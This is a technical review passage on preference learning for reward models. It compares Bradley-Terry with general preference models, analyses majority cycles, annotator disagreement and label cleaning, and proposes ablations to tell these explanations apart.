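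Xie and colleagues prove that, when annotators differ in precision and enough data are available, their model estimates the scores more precisely than one that assumes all annotators are equally noisy. The proof assumes that all annotators share the same underlying scores. They apply the model to tasks such as judging the workload of delivery routes, so their results don't show how much it would improve a language-model reward. The method also requires knowing who labelled each pair. The scale gate in GPM and HRC can't replace it because the gate's only input is the prompt. The gate also helped inconsistently in the earlier ablations.

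### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

If annotators' identities are missing, a model can attach the noise to the responses. A simple version gives each response a mean reward m and a standard deviation d. The annotator perceives a normally distributed value for each response and picks the higher one, so

p(a,b) = Φ([m(a) − m(b)] / √[d(a)² + d(b)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, response 1 beats the others 60% and 69% of the time, and response 2 beats response 3 in 92% of comparisons. These are the same win rates as in the example with separately assigned annotators. Pooled votes alone therefore can't show whether the annotator was careless or response 1 was hard to judge.

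This model still cannot represent a cycle, but it ranks response 1 first, where BT ranks response 2 first.

Estimating uncertainty has not clearly improved accuracy. URM, an uncertainty-aware reward model that Lou and colleagues released in 2024, is closely related to the first Skywork-Reward models. Liu and colleagues tested the Llama-3.1-8B version of each.

| Test | Skywork-Reward | URM |
|---|---|---|
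| RewardBench | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| PPE Preference | 62.1 | 60.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| RMB | 69.2 | 65.7 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| JudgeBench | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| Average | 70.1 | 69.9 |

URM leads on five of the seven tests but has a slightly lower average. Its 0.4-point gain on RewardBench alone would look like a small success. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the two models were trained differently. An uncertainty estimate could still be useful in other ways, such as deciding when to ask a person.

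Changes to the loss or architecture have a similarly mixed record on a larger base model, Gemma-2-27B. Liu and colleagues found that the original Skywork-Reward model, version 0.2, had the highest average score, 71.2. One modified version, QRM, scored 0.1 points higher on RewardBench but averaged 65.0. They cite GPM among the alternative methods but report no results for a GPM model, and they warn that the finding may not extend beyond this series of models.

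### Cleaning the labels and keeping Bradley-Terry

Liu and colleagues started from the 80,000-pair Skywork dataset that Huang and colleagues used to compare BT, GPM and HRC. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly with AI-generated text, and selected 26 million of them for training.

In the first stage, people verified some of the labels, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. The team then trained a reward model on the data so far and tested it against these verified labels. Where the model made mistakes, the team retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool, and language models relabelled them, using verified pairs as examples. The team repeated this process eight times, accumulating about one million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models selected or relabelled the remaining pairs automatically.

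The resulting Llama-3.1-8B reward model scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, up from 71.8 for its predecessor on the same base. HRC gained 0.85 points over BT on that base and benchmark. The new model has both far more training data and cleaner labels, but an ablation on an earlier version of the dataset helps separate their effects. Each cell gives the average score across several benchmarks.

| Labels used in the first stage | Seed data | After eight rounds |
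|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by a reward model and language models only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, human-guided filtering added 6.8 points over the original labels, even though it removed data. Reversing the labels judged wrong added another 4.0. In the second stage, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement. The gain from cleaning therefore can't be explained by more data, or by a more expressive preference model, because the model was Bradley-Terry throughout.

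Much of the benefit seems to come from checking facts. In a separate test on one round of data, the starting reward model averaged 71.0. The average rose to 71.4 with labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when annotators also got a description of the task and what a good answer needs, and to 74.2 with the full protocol, which added search engines and language models. Annotators can use a search engine to find out that a confident answer is false, but not to resolve a cycle between equally defensible styles.

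### What the cleaning did to cycles and near-ties

In the paper's appendix, Liu and colleagues describe BT as a smooth approximation to noisy and partly intransitive preferences. They expect cycles mainly among near-ties between answers that differ in style but not substance, on subjective questions with several defensible answers, and where groups of annotators disagree. Language models classified about 75% of the pairs as objective and 74% as having low controversy. Liu and colleagues say that cycles and conflicting labels cluster in the remaining quarter.

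The paper gives no count of cycles before or after cleaning. As evidence of greater consistency, it reports that human-guided labelling agreed with the verified labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. Those figures show that the labels became more accurate, but correcting a label doesn't necessarily remove a cycle.

Near-ties may account for some of the gain. Annotators discarded a pair when they couldn't tell which response was better, for example when both asked the user to clarify and differed only in wording. The team also noticed in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. Inconsistent labels might hurt BT on unrelated prompts in this way, though the team did not study the effect in detail.

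The second stage could also have removed genuine cycles. It checked the original labels with a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A label passed if it matched the preference of the gold model and that of either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The gold model gives each response one score, so at least one label in any cycle must contradict its scores and fail the check. The surviving labels are therefore easier for BT to fit.

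Even so, the cleaned data improved predictions of real human choices. On PPE Preference, which consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, the Llama-3.1-8B model's score rose from 62.2 to 77.3. Any harm from deleting genuine cycles must have been small compared with the benefit of better labels and more data. A general preference model trained on data cleaned without a scalar filter might do better. Liu and colleagues leave combining their dataset with such models to future work.

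## Annotators who disagree, and a test on repeated comparisons

The careful and careless annotators in the previous section agreed on what makes a response good. Real annotators often disagree, because some like long answers and others like short ones. Such disagreement can produce a majority cycle, but it can also make BT rank responses in the wrong order when there is no cycle, so evidence of disagreement isn't evidence of cycles. Studies find that annotators disagree a great deal. There is much less evidence on cycles, and most of it comes from the choices of language models, not people.

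### How consistent annotators form a cycle

The three rankings in the first section's example of Condorcet's paradox could each belong to a different annotator. Ann ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, Ben ranks them 2, 3, 1, and Cara ranks them 3, 1, 2.

| Preference | Ann | Ben | Cara | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | yes | no | yes | 2/3 |
| 2 over 3 | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| 3 over 1 | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |

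Every strict ranking agrees with either one or two of these three preferences. Agreeing with all three would be a cycle, and agreeing with none would be the same cycle in reverse. For any group of consistent annotators, therefore,

1 ≤ p(1,2) + p(2,3) + p(3,1) ≤ 2.

The average of the three pairs can't exceed two-thirds, though a single pair can. Ann, Ben and Cara's preferences reach this limit exactly, as do the examples that Munos et al. and Swamy et al. used for self-play.

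The same limit applies when one person's ranking changes from moment to moment, as in the model that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) applied to human choices. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* notes that for up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce any set of choice probabilities that stays within the limit for every three options. A cycle whose edges average two-thirds or less can therefore occur without anyone's preferences being cyclic at any moment.

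If the majorities in a three-way cycle are large enough, some annotators must hold the cycle themselves. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer C to A. The average annotator then holds 2.25 of these three preferences. An annotator with consistent preferences can hold at most two, and one who holds the cycle has all three, so at least a quarter of the annotators must hold the cycle.

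This reasoning depends on the same mix of people judging all three pairs. If Ann labels only the first pair in the table, Ben only the second and Cara only the third, the data contain a unanimous cycle with a sum of 3, although all three annotators are consistent. Zhang and colleagues built their cyclic datasets for testing GPM in a similar way, using a different criterion to decide each pair. Raters who each applied one criterion to all three pairs could not produce such strong cycles.

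Exceeding the limit also differs from having a majority cycle. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that WST and the mixture model don't imply each other. Ann, Ben and Cara's combined preferences violate WST but fit the mixture model. If everyone prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, but only 51% prefer 1 to 3, the sum is 2.49. This is above the limit, so some of these people must be inconsistent, but the majorities still rank the responses 1, 2, 3.

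### What Bradley-Terry learns from the pool

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction they followed, which differs between labels when developers merge a dataset about helpfulness with one about harmlessness.

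They prove that BT combines hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that pairs are sampled uniformly at random and that each response can have any score. Borda count gives the same ranking by average win rate as in the earlier triads, and the result holds even when the votes come from groups with opposite tastes.

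Borda count ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off, so most of them prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. Suppose leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to 80% of customers, while including it is worth 10 points to the other 20%. Including it has the higher average value, 2 points against 0.8, but loses 80% of comparisons. A general preference model wouldn't help, because it would also learn that leaving the grant out wins 80% of the time.

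A general preference model can help when disagreement makes the average win rate misleading. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3 and the other 40% rank them 2, 3, 1. Response 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time, and response 2 always beats response 3. The average win rates are 60%, 70% and 20%, so BT ranks response 2 first and gets the comparison between responses 1 and 2 wrong. A general preference model can get all three pairs right.

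This example contains no cycle, because the annotators hold only two strict rankings and the majority on every pair follows the larger group's ranking. Disagreement alone can therefore give a general preference model higher pairwise accuracy. That may not make the model more useful. Response 1 wins every majority vote, but 40% of people rank it last, while everyone ranks response 2 first or second.

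### Why pairs alone can't reveal the groups

If the data doesn't identify the annotators, very different populations can produce the same pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3 and half rank them 3, 2, 1. Every pair then splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them 2, 1, 3 and half 3, 1, 2, or if everyone chooses by coin toss. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that recovering the types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses.

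The same problem arises in working out who holds a cycle. Ann, Ben and Cara produce two-thirds majorities on all three pairs, and so does a population in which a third of people hold the cycle themselves and the rest decide each pair by coin toss. No model trained on the pooled pairs, however flexible, could distinguish these populations. They could be distinguished if each person labelled all three pairs and the data recorded who gave each label. None of the triads from annotators like Ann, Ben and Cara would then be circular, compared with half in the other population.

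Some disagreement also comes from missing information about the user. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite agreement rates as low as about 65% between annotators choosing between two responses. They note that the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and an annotator who doesn't know this has to guess.

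To study this, the team used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 examples in which one context favours one response and another context reverses the preference. They trained a reward model to use the context, and it predicted these preferences better than GPT-4 or the much larger Llama 3 70B. Their model scores each response separately, so it can't represent a cycle within one context. The examples are artificial and deliberately easy to judge once the context is known. Still, they show that conflicting labels don't always require a general preference model, since adding the missing context to the prompt may be enough.

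### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets that keep each annotator's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of their judgements were ties or slight preferences. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

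The team then read samples of diverging pairs to find the causes. These were the most common ones, and a pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
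| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Most of this disagreement reflects taste or interpretation, so it shouldn't be treated as random error, but it doesn't necessarily lead to cycles. Length, the most common cause, can't produce a majority cycle on its own if each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. Suppose response 1 is short, 2 is medium and 3 is long. Nobody ranks 2 last, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 also prefers 1 to 3. If a majority prefers 1 to 2, a majority therefore prefers 1 to 3, so there can't be a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. The same argument starting from response 3 rules out the reverse cycle. Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948.

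Cycles can occur when annotators give different weights to several features, such as length, format and complexity. Many of the pairs on which annotators disagree have more than one cause of disagreement, so cycles may well arise this way, but the table doesn't show how often.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among annotators. They trained models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the reward gap between the two responses in each of 500 held-out pairs per dataset. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, combined by majority, the average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the one for ties. The team reports the same tendency for Bradley-Terry models,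 even those trained on each annotator's label separately.

A small reward gap therefore did not predict disagreement. The BT models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on AUROC, which here measures how well a small gap identifies the pairs that divided annotators. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score of 1 would mean that every divided pair had a smaller gap than every other pair.

The BT formula can represent an even split by giving both responses the same reward, so these results don't show that the formula fails on divided pairs. The network apparently didn't learn to predict from the text which pairs would divide people.

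The team's alternative model gives each response an average reward and a variance, like the uncertainty model in the previous section. Its training also accounts for people judging similar responses alike. The model detected disagreement better, with AUROC scores of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted annotators' choices only 0.1 percentage points more accurately than the best BT model on each dataset. Recognising disagreement therefore barely improved accuracy, the measure on which GPM and HRC report their gains. A model that can represent cycles might do better, but the team did not test one.

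### A test on repeated choices

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young measure how far preferences depart from a consistent order, which the results above do not. They tested seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas.

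Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in a set repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. This gives an estimated probability for every pair and therefore covers all 19,600 triads. The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by average win rate.
2. Take each triad in that order, as i, j and k, and measure how far p(i,k) falls below the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k). If it doesn't fall below, record zero. The average over all triads is the SST deficit.
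3. Fit a non-decreasing curve that predicts each pair's probability from the difference in average win rates.
4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve and compare their deficits with the real one.

The third step adapts work from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024). The curve's predicted probability never falls as the difference in win rates grows, so the curve obeys strong stochastic transitivity (SST). Any deficit in the simulated data therefore comes from the limited number of samples.

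The real deficit was significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly every combination of model and task. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test with the wording and presentation order held fixed. Every test was significant at the 5% level, and most had a p-value of 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 simulations allow. The typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

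The tests with a fixed order are less convincing than they look, because a preference for whichever item comes first can alone cause SST violations. Suppose items x, y and z have BT scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and the model adds 1 to the score of the first item shown. If z always comes before the other two, and x comes before y, then x beats y 82% of the time and y beats z 62% of the time. SST then requires x to beat z at least 82% of the time, but it does so only 73% of the time. The original test avoids this problem by combining both orders equally.

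### What the null hypothesis leaves out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility, however noisy, can explain the violations. But as the first section noted, their null hypothesis leaves out noise that varies between items, which can violate SST without creating a cycle.

For example, suppose three items have average scores of 3, 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 3 for item 1 and 0.5 for the others. Item 1 then beats item 2 in 74% of comparisons, item 2 beats item 3 in 92%, and item 1 beats item 3 in 84%. The majorities follow the order of the average scores, but the triad has an SST deficit of 8 points, so with enough samples of many such triads, the test would reject its null hypothesis.

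Unequal noise seems especially likely when models compare facts. A language model may know New York's population well but be very unsure of Denver's. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared cities, 13.8% of triads that included Denver violated SST, compared with an average of 5.7%. (The paper's appendix gives an overall rate of 42% for the same model, so the 5.7% and 42% figures must use different definitions.) If the model's estimate for Denver varies widely and its estimates for other cities are fairly stable, Denver will appear in more violations. Chawla and colleagues call this pattern structured confusion about particular items, but interpret it as a mixture of several rankings.

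They acknowledge that correlated noise, rather than several rankings, could explain the results, and that their model can't distinguish the two without further assumptions. The same caution applies to unequal noise.

### Fitting several rankings at once

The paper's mixture model assumes that a language model switches between up to five rankings. On each comparison it uses ranking k with probability π_k. With probability α_k it then answers at random, and otherwise it follows BT with that ranking's scores θ. The chance that item i beats item j is

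p(i,j) = the sum over k of π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)].

Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Each cell in the table below gives this number, followed by the median SST excess from the tests with fixed order and wording. A dash means the paper gives no figure, and an asterisk marks an unreliable fit of the mixture.

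| Who chose | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 / 0.078 | 4.08 / 0.021 | 1.64* / 0.024 | 2.99 / 0.017 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 / 0.026 | 1.99 / 0.019 | 2.00 / 0.012 | 2.18 / 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 / 0.086 | 1.00 / 0.041 | 1.00 / 0.028 | 1.00 / 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 / 0.033 | 1.00 / 0.031 | 3.12 / 0.011 | 1.00 / 0.011 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 / 0.092 | 1.00 / 0.077 | 3.49* / 0.058 | 4.86 / 0.063 |
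| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* / 0.039 | 4.48 / 0.055 | 1.88 / 0.038 | 3.03 / 0.030 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 / 0.086 | 2.97* / – | 1.00 / 0.017 | 1.11 / 0.000 |
| People | 2.57 / – | – | – | – |

The violations persist where the fit finds only one ranking, although they should largely disappear there if switching between rankings caused them. The eight combinations with an effective number of 1.00 have an average excess of 0.033, compared with 0.041 for the others. OLMo's judgements of half-lives have one of the larger excesses in the table, yet the fit finds a single ranking. One BT ranking with some random answers obeys SST, so it can't explain that excess. The order effect described above may be part of the explanation, because the mixture was fitted to both orders together.

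The fit also depends heavily on its assumptions. It uses only the number of wins in each pair, so the identification problem described earlier applies. It can separate the rankings only because it assumes that each one follows BT and that some scores are more likely than others before seeing the data. In tests on artificial data generated by the same mixture model, it recovered up to four rankings well. These tests show that the method works if the mixture model is true, but they don't show whether the language models' choices come from such a mixture.

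Better prediction of unseen comparisons would be stronger evidence for the mixture. Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for one-fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and measured the squared error on the hidden pairs. They repeated this until each fifth had been hidden once. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as both ordinary BT and a version with one ranking and random answers. The largest improvements were on the Moral Machine and half-lives, with little or none on jokes and cities.

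The paper says the results on jokes and cities were weak because the models had nearly one ranking there. But its fits gave several rankings for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities, so extra rankings didn't reliably improve prediction. The comparison also leaves out models with unequal noise and models that can represent cycles, such as GPM. The results show that one BT ranking is often too simple, but several different models could have produced the same improvement.

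### What the paper finds about people

The paper's only human evidence is one mixture fit to people's choices in the Moral Machine, since neither the SST test nor the test on hidden pairs covers people. The fit gives weights of 59%, 26% and 15% to three rankings. The first tends to favor saving children and pregnant women, and the second tends to favor saving law-abiding, high-status people, such as doctors and executives. Chawla and colleagues don't interpret the third.

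These weights show disagreement, but they don't show a cycle. The largest ranking has more than half the weight, so it would decide every majority if choices under it always followed it. If choices are noisy, a cycle requires at least one majority to go against the largest ranking. For that to happen, choices under this ranking must match it less than 85% of the time (50/59) on that pair, and choices under the other rankings must mostly go the other way. Some triads may meet this condition, but the paper doesn't report how many.

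The paper does show one apparent majority cycle in a language model. GPT-OSS 20B tends to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. With 19,600 triads to choose from, a single example is little evidence of how common cycles are. A count of WST violations would be more informative. The paper's appendix mentions such a measure, but its results table covers only SST and a measure of departures from BT.

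### How common are majority cycles?

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) directly measured intransitivity in a language model used as a judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which compared responses from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The model's overall preferences were intransitive in 10.8% of cases, and its judgements of instruction following in 8.5%. A judge whose underlying preferences contain no cycles can produce a similar rate by chance. If preferences follow BT and the judge picks response 1 over 2 and response 2 over 3 with 75% probability each, 11% of triads are circular. The judge's verdicts also don't measure human preferences, although developers often use such verdicts as training data.

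*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity in people as relatively scarce, citing Regenwetter and colleagues. In the study of frontal brain damage mentioned earlier, people chose repeatedly among five items, with 15 choices for each pair. According to its title, people with the damage made unstable but transitive choices. That supports the idea that inconsistent choices often come from changing rankings rather than a stable cycle. But such studies examine individuals, not the pooled preferences that reward models learn from.

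The choice of test matters too. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticise an index of intransitivity that isn't based on a model of how people choose. They reclassify the participants with two tests, WST and the mixture of rankings. For pooled preferences, WST would show whether the majorities form a cycle, and the mixture test would show whether consistent annotators could have produced it.

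*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking, drawn independently from a Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

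The theorem's certainty comes largely from the number of triads, since a cycle somewhere among many responses is much more likely than a cycle in any one triad. With three annotators and equal weights, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to assign rankings to three responses. Only 12 of them produce a majority cycle, because the annotators must hold the same three rankings as Ann, Ben and Cara, or their reversals, in some order. If all 216 are equally likely, the chance of a cycle in one triad is 5.6%. But ten responses contain 120 triads, so the expected number of cyclic triads is about seven.

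The cycles in the theorem also concern the majorities among the annotators sampled, not the underlying probabilities. The paper's introduction describes a model in which an annotator ranks a above b with probability w(a)/[w(a) + w(b)], where w is a response's weight. This is BT with a reward of ln w. If the number of annotators grew without limit while the responses stayed the same, the majorities would follow the order of the weights and the cycles would disappear. The theorem therefore shows that small panels will often produce cycles when they rank many responses, even if the population's preferences fit BT perfectly. It doesn't estimate how often a large population of annotators prefers chatbot answers in a cycle.

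None of these studies measures that rate, and the datasets in *Diverging Preferences* can't supply it. MultiPref has four judgements per pair but only two responses per prompt, so it contains no triads. Researchers could measure the rate directly by adding a third response to each prompt and having many people judge all three pairs. With more than three responses, Singh and Davidov's method could show which ones are involved in a cycle. It represents departures from a ranking as a small number of elementary loops and selects the loops that the data support.

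## Ablations that would tell the explanations apart

None of the eight cases compares two models that differ only in whether they can represent a cycle. A small change to GPM would allow such a comparison, and four further tests could check the result. Researchers have run parts of this programme, mostly on language models' choices, but those runs don't compare BT with a general preference model on triads that people have judged many times.

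### What each case controlled

Gains are in percentage points over BT.

| Case | Reported gain | Could a test item contain a cycle? | Controlled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM, RewardBench | 7.4 at most; 1.2 and 0.7 in the re-run | No | Training settings, in the re-run | Ties, noise, disagreement, chance |
| HRC, RewardBench 2 | 1.7 and 0.85 | No | Data, base model | Tuning, noise, extra ranking term, chance |
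| A-or-B classifier, RewardBench | 2.5 | No | Data, base model | Joint reading, training recipe |
| Self-play with learned judges, AlpacaEval | GPM: −4.5 to −1.4; HRC: 0.1 to 2.9 | No | Length, number of rounds | Quality of the judge, chance |
| Self-play on simulated preferences | Equal or better, even without cycles | In one condition of four | Presence of cycles | True preferences against a learned reward |
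| TODO, RewardBench | 0.9 to 3.3 | No | Cycles, data | Margin in the loss |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, RewardBench 2 | 12.3 over an earlier BT model | No | Cycles | Near-ties against wrong labels |
| Mixture of rankings, held-out pairs | Lower error in most combinations | Yes | Sampling noise, prompt wording | Unequal noise, cycles |

The largest gain came from a Bradley-Terry model with more and cleaner data. In six of the eight cases, no test item could contain a cycle.

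Without repeated runs, the gains of GPM and HRC could still be due to chance. For each base model, the RewardBench 2 scores of the eight HRC versions that Huang and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If repeated runs of a single model vary as much, detecting a half-point lead with 80% power would take about eight runs per model.

### Seven models on the same data

A better experiment would train seven models on the same set of human comparisons, with several responses per prompt, ties marked, and a record of who gave each label. All seven would start from the same base model and have similar numbers of parameters. Each would get the same number of random seeds and the same number of tuning trials, judged on separate validation prompts.

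| Model | How it treats a pair | What a lead would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned BT | r(a) − r(b) | Over untuned BT: the usual baseline is weak |
| BT with ties | BT plus a tie outcome | Forcing a winner on tied pairs hurts BT |
| BT with modelled noise | Reward difference divided by a noise level | Some pairs or annotators are noisier than others |
| Free link | A learned curve turns reward differences into probabilities | The logistic curve is wrong, perhaps because of random label flips |
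| Mixture of BT models | One reward for each group of annotators | Annotators disagree |
| Constrained general model | Any scores that keep a consistent order | Preferences break BT but still rank the responses |
| Unconstrained general model | Any scores | Over the constrained model: cycles may help |

The four models after tuned BT each relax a different assumption, so each needs its own comparison with tuned BT. For the noise model, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows how BT arises as a special case when each response's reward is a random variable. If the difference between two perceived rewards follows a logistic distribution with mean μ and scale s, the first response wins with probability σ(μ/s). BT assumes the same s for every pair, while the noise model lets s vary.

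Working versions of the free link also exist. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) learns a non-decreasing curve and compares it with standard BT on synthetic and real data. It measures errors in the predicted probabilities separately from errors in the ranking, which is useful because a better curve can improve the probabilities without changing any winner. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) applies the same idea to training a language model directly on preferences, and warns that assuming the wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the model.

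The mixture's results need the most careful interpretation because the mixture can represent a majority cycle. If Ann, Ben and Cara each get their own reward, their pooled votes form the cycle described earlier. But the mixture would also beat BT if annotators disagreed without forming a cycle, so beating BT isn't by itself evidence of cycles. As long as the noise is symmetric, the ties, noise and free-link models always predict that the response with the higher reward is more likely to win than lose, so their gains can't come from predicting cycles.

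Only the comparison between the constrained and unconstrained general models isolates the effect of cycles, because the two differ only in whether they can represent them. If the unconstrained model predicts preferences better, the mixture model can help explain why. If the mixture predicts the same cycles equally well, that would suggest the cycles come from disagreement between people whose individual preferences are consistent.

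*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* comes closest to running this sequence. It includes BT and a mixture, and it tests a free link separately. But its data are language models' choices, and it includes neither of the general models.

### Two models that differ only in cycles

One way to build the constrained model is to use the earlier formula for unequal noise,

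s(a,b) = β(a,b) × [r(a) − r(b)],

where β is positive and the same for both orders of the responses, so no cycle can occur. With a free β for every pair, this formula can represent any preferences that satisfy WST.

Shah and colleagues prove that under SST, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows, but that WST alone does not permit meaningful estimation. WST determines which response wins each pair but not by how much, so labels on other pairs give little information about the probability for an unlabeled pair. A model constrained to satisfy WST therefore needs further structure, and the unconstrained model should have the same structure. Otherwise, the difference between them might have nothing to do with cycles.

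The two-entry GPM without unit length allows a simple ablation. It scores a pair as a₁b₂ − b₁a₂. In the constrained version, the network passes b through a function that outputs only positive numbers, so the ratio a/b ranks the responses. The unconstrained version lets b have either sign and has the same number of trained weights.

For any one prompt, cycles are all that the unconstrained version adds. To see why, draw each response's vector as an arrow from the centre of a circle. Turning all the arrows by the same angle leaves every score unchanged. If the arrows fit within a half-turn, turning them together can make every b positive, and the constrained version can then produce the same scores. If they don't fit, some three arrows surround the centre, and those three responses beat one another in a loop. (Exact ties are an exception, since two arrows pointing in opposite directions also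 tie.)

This is also a fair test of the reported gains, because the two-entry GPM did slightly better than the four-entry one in the re-run on RewardBench. The same comparison is harder with a classifier that reads both responses together. Its constrained version must choose the winner from rewards calculated separately for each response, so it would lose the benefit of reading them together as well as the ability to represent cycles.

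Even if the two GPM versions performed equally well, people's preferences might still contain cycles. The cycles could be rare, or the network might be unable to predict them from the text.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether a model picks the winner. In the earlier triad with 73% agreement on every pair, BT picks all three winners but predicts win rates of 66%, 66% and 80%. A model that predicts 73% for every pair fits the preferences better but has the same accuracy.

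Held-out likelihood detects the difference, which accuracy would miss with any number of labels. It measures how much probability a model gave to the choices in data it did not train on, usually as the average of −ln p(recorded choice), where lower is better. In this triad, the average is 0.593 for BT and 0.582 for the better model. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 1,100 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap.

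The constant term in the decomposition by Pukdee and colleagues depends only on the data, so it cancels when we compare two models on the same held-out labels. The difference in the models' average losses therefore estimates how much closer one is to the true preferences than the other.

Likelihood heavily penalises overconfidence, so a BT model with the right ranking but rewards ten times too large would score badly. Researchers should therefore rescale each model's scores by one constant, fitted on the validation prompts, before comparing likelihoods.

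Papers comparing the two kinds of model should also report results by margin, meaning the size of the majority on each pair. If no annotator's own preferences contain a cycle, the three majorities in a cycle average at most two-thirds, so any advantage general preference models get from such cycles should come mostly from fairly even pairs. An advantage on pairs with 90% agreement would suggest another cause. The margin should come from separate human labels, because a margin predicted by a model may reflect the errors under study.

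Accuracy can still roughly indicate how common cycles would have to be. In a cycle with three 60% majorities, a perfect general model matches 60% of new labels. The best possible ranking gets two of the three majorities right, so it matches 53.3%. If such cycles were the only difference between the models, they would have to make up 18% of test pairs to produce GPM's 1.2-point lead on Gemma in the re-run. With two-thirds majorities, the share falls to 11%.

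### Four interventions

Four interventions can supplement the sequence of models. The table lists the effect each should have on a general model's lead over tuned BT under each explanation.

| Source of the lead | Break the model's cycles at test time | Remove circular triads, not random pairs | Train on simulated BT labels | Test on triads with many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cycles | Shrinks | Shrinks | Disappears | Appears in cyclic triads |
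| Forced ties | Stays | May shrink | Disappears | Appears in triads with many ties |
| Unequal noise | Stays | May shrink | Disappears | Appears in consistent triads where people change their answers |
| Disagreement without a cycle | Stays | May shrink | Disappears | Appears in consistent triads where people repeat their answers |
| Weak BT baseline | Stays | Stays | Stays | Appears everywhere, even where BT fits |
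| Joint reading | Stays | Stays | May stay | Appears where responses share most of their text |
| Preference for longer answers | Stays | Stays | May stay | Disappears between answers of equal length |

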